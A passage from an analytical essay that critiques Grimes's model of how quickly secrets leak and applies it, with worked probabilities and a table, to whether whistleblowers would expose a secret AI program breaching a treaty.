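Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to give the supposed conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For 500 people, that figure gives a chance of disclosure of about 0.2 percent in one year and 1 percent in five. The FBI figure, 60 times higher, gives 12 percent in one year and 46 percent in five. At Grimes's lowest figure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 percent risk of exposure, although news coverage presented the paper as proof that big secrets come out.

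The paper also contained a mathematical error. Jonathan Jones pointed out in a post on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), that one equation was wrong whenever the number of conspirators changed. For a shrinking group, the equation made the chance that the secret had already come out rise and then fall, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation. The error did not affect groups of constant size, so the correction did not change Grimes's estimates of p or the results for 500 people.

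Other readers objected that three cases were too few. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Even so, one exposure date is weak evidence of the underlying risk. A standard calculation shows that a secret exposed after six years is compatible with yearly risks that differ by a factor of nearly 150.

Hagen (2022) raises a more serious objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, which is that Grimes counted everyone in an institution, although far fewer people would have known the secret. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. Grimes acknowledged this and chose high counts on purpose, because they make p smaller. If only 1,000 people had known about PRISM, the same method would give a p about 30 times higher, and a program of 500 people would have a 26 percent chance of disclosure in five years.

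Another bias works in the opposite direction, because Grimes studied only secrets that came out. His method could therefore make people look more likely to reveal secrets than they are. He thought his high headcounts more than made up for this, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets have been kept. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals.

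The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer match for a secret breach of a treaty. If 3,000 of its staff understood what it was, and the secret lasted 17 years, Grimes's method gives each person about a 14 in a million chance of exposing it each year. At that rate, a program of 500 people would have about a 3 percent chance of disclosure in five years. The figure of 3,000 is a guess, and people in a democracy might be much more likely to talk.

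### When loyalty is shared

The basic formula is correct only if people decide independently, but colleagues hear the same briefings, fear the same punishments and notice how managers treat the first person to complain. These influences could make everyone more or less loyal at once.

Suppose that p is the same for all 500 people, but outsiders don't know whether it is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent and consider the two equally likely. The five-year chance of disclosure is then the average of 92 percent and 22 percent, which is 57 percent. Averaging the two values of p first and then using the formula gives 75 percent. That is too high because if p is 0.1 percent there would probably be several disclosures, and the extra ones do not make a disclosure more likely if p is 0.01 percent.

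The gap grows as p becomes more uncertain. If we add Grimes's lowest figure as a third equally likely value of p, the correct chance of a disclosure is 38 percent, but averaging p first gives 60 percent.

In the example with two possible values, five years without a disclosure would raise the probability that the workforce is the more loyal one from 50 percent to about 90 percent. The chance of a disclosure in the following five years would then be only 29 percent. An inspectorate that has heard nothing for five years should therefore expect that, if the program exists, whistleblowers are less likely to reveal it in the next five.

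Time may also matter less than the formula implies because whistleblowers tend to act soon after discovering wrongdoing. Most of those studied by Beri and Baker first reported it within a year. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, however, Grimes describes his model as memoryless, meaning that a person who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it in the next year as someone who learned it yesterday. In a program with a stable staff, most of the risk might come early, then rise again whenever new people joined or existing staff learned something worse.

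### Screening staff and limiting who knows

Screening at entry mainly lowers p, while need-to-know rules mainly lower N. In the example with ten likely disclosers, screening that replaced eight of them with loyal people would cut the chance of a disclosure within five years from 94 percent to 53 percent. Replacing all ten would cut it to 22 percent. Screening therefore has to catch nearly every likely discloser to keep the secret safe.

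Removing people later could backfire. Grimes suggests that if conspirators disappeared quickly, the rest might panic and become more likely to talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on AI companies that automate their research in secret, argues that the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the development as well as the number of people who know. This is a reason to expect p to rise as a program gets closer to its goal.

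The number of people who need to know is uncertain too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks that only hundreds of them are critical to progress. Baker and colleagues found that OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, while Google listed 1,254 contributors of all kinds to Gemini. If AI systems did most of the research, it might be enough for 20 people to know.

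This table gives the chance of at least one disclosure in five years for each of these numbers and for a program of 500.

| Yearly chance per person | 20 people | 85 people | 500 people | 1,254 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustration) | 10% | 35% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, FBI case) | 2% | 10% | 46% | 78% |
| 0.01% (illustration) | 1% | 4% | 22% | 47% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, PRISM case) | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1% | 2.5% |

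Even with the highest value of p, a program of 20 people would probably keep its secret for five years. Grimes likewise concludes that when a secret lasts, the small number of people who know it is probably a bigger reason than any unusual discretion.

However, a state cannot fully control N, because people outside a program can find out about it. Hagen cites the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith's point that none of the whistleblowers in Grimes's three cases was a conspirator. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, learned of it through his job at the health service that ran it. N should therefore include people who might work out what the program is, as well as those managers have told.

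### Why survey results cannot supply p

A percentage from a survey is a poor estimate of p. In the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, 25 percent of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons said they would speak out. If p were 25 percent, a program of only 20 people would have a 99.7 percent chance of disclosure in its first year, but thousands of people in the Soviet program kept its secret for far longer.

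The survey answer is about a different act, and the people who gave it had not joined a secret program and risked nothing by answering. It is also a share of people, whereas p is a yearly rate. If a quarter of a group would speak out when they first learned of a project, another quarter would not necessarily do so every year.

Surveys are also too small to find a handful of disclosers. Suppose 160 people, the number who replied to CSET, were a random sample of a program's staff, and all of them honestly said they would never disclose the program. By a standard calculation, the true share of willing disclosers could still be almost 2 percent, or nine people in a program of 500.

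Surveys about ethics would miss some people who disclose. At least ten of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have a grudge, usually in addition to a moral motive. An engineer who approves of a program may still expose it after losing a promotion.

Better research methods would not entirely solve the problem. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) sort the available methods into imagined scenarios, people's memories of past events, staged situations and economic games, and call valid measurement important but difficult. Staged situations come closest to real behavior, but researchers could not ethically make participants believe they faced years in prison.

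### From knowing to being believed

To make a disclosure that could stop a program, a person must know about the program, judge it wrong, decide to disclose it, act on that decision and be believed. If N includes only people who know about the program, the formula already covers the first of these five steps, and p is the chance that one such person gets through the other four.

Suppose that in a given year 20 percent of informed people judge the program wrong, 5 percent of those decide to disclose it, 20 percent of those act, and half of those convince someone who can respond. Multiplying these invented figures gives a p of 0.1 percent. Halving all four would divide p by 16 and lower the five-year chance for 500 people from 92 percent to 14 percent. Modest optimism at every step can therefore make the result very misleading.

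Most of the evidence on **knowing** is about who discloses. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were insiders, and roughly 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. People with a broad view of an organization are probably better placed to recognize wrongdoing. The number of people who would have such a view of a classified AI program is unknown.

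The evidence from AI workers is most plentiful on **judging a program wrong**, and it comes from surveys, petitions and resignations. It covers weapons, surveillance and reckless development, but not a secret breach of a treaty. People who have taken part in a program can still change their minds, since between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had been complicit in what they reported.

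Psychologists have studied **deciding to disclose** more than the later steps. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe the choice as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, and ran five studies to test whether people report more when fairness norms outweigh loyalty norms. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes related research in which 150 people from many professions underestimated how much loyalty and concern for others mattered in whistleblowing, and apparently greatly overestimated how much organizational factors did. This is some evidence against the circumstances view, though the research covered ordinary workplaces.

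Many people who object never report what they object to. In the experiment by Bocchiaro and colleagues, 14 percent of students refused to cooperate but did not report the experimenter, and only 9 percent reported him. In Beri and Baker's sample, which leaves out people who stayed silent, at least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers feared retaliation and at least five feared legal consequences.

**Acting** on the decision means finding someone to tell and reaching them before security staff notice. At least 77 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers reported while they still worked for the organization. All four who sought anonymity got it, though two later lost it. There is no comparable record of people who tried to expose a secret program and failed to reach anyone, so there is almost no evidence for estimating how likely this step is to succeed.

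Grimes assumes that one leak is enough, which leaves out the difficulty of being believed. Hagen points out that Snowden was not the first to reveal mass surveillance by the NSA. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. Little changed until Snowden supplied documents. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. Another group of insiders sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers, but it had no effect. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him.

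These people eventually became known, so even their cases provide little evidence about true reports that officials dismissed for good. An AI treaty could make this step easier, because inspectors with the right to visit a suspected site would not need a worker to bring them proof.
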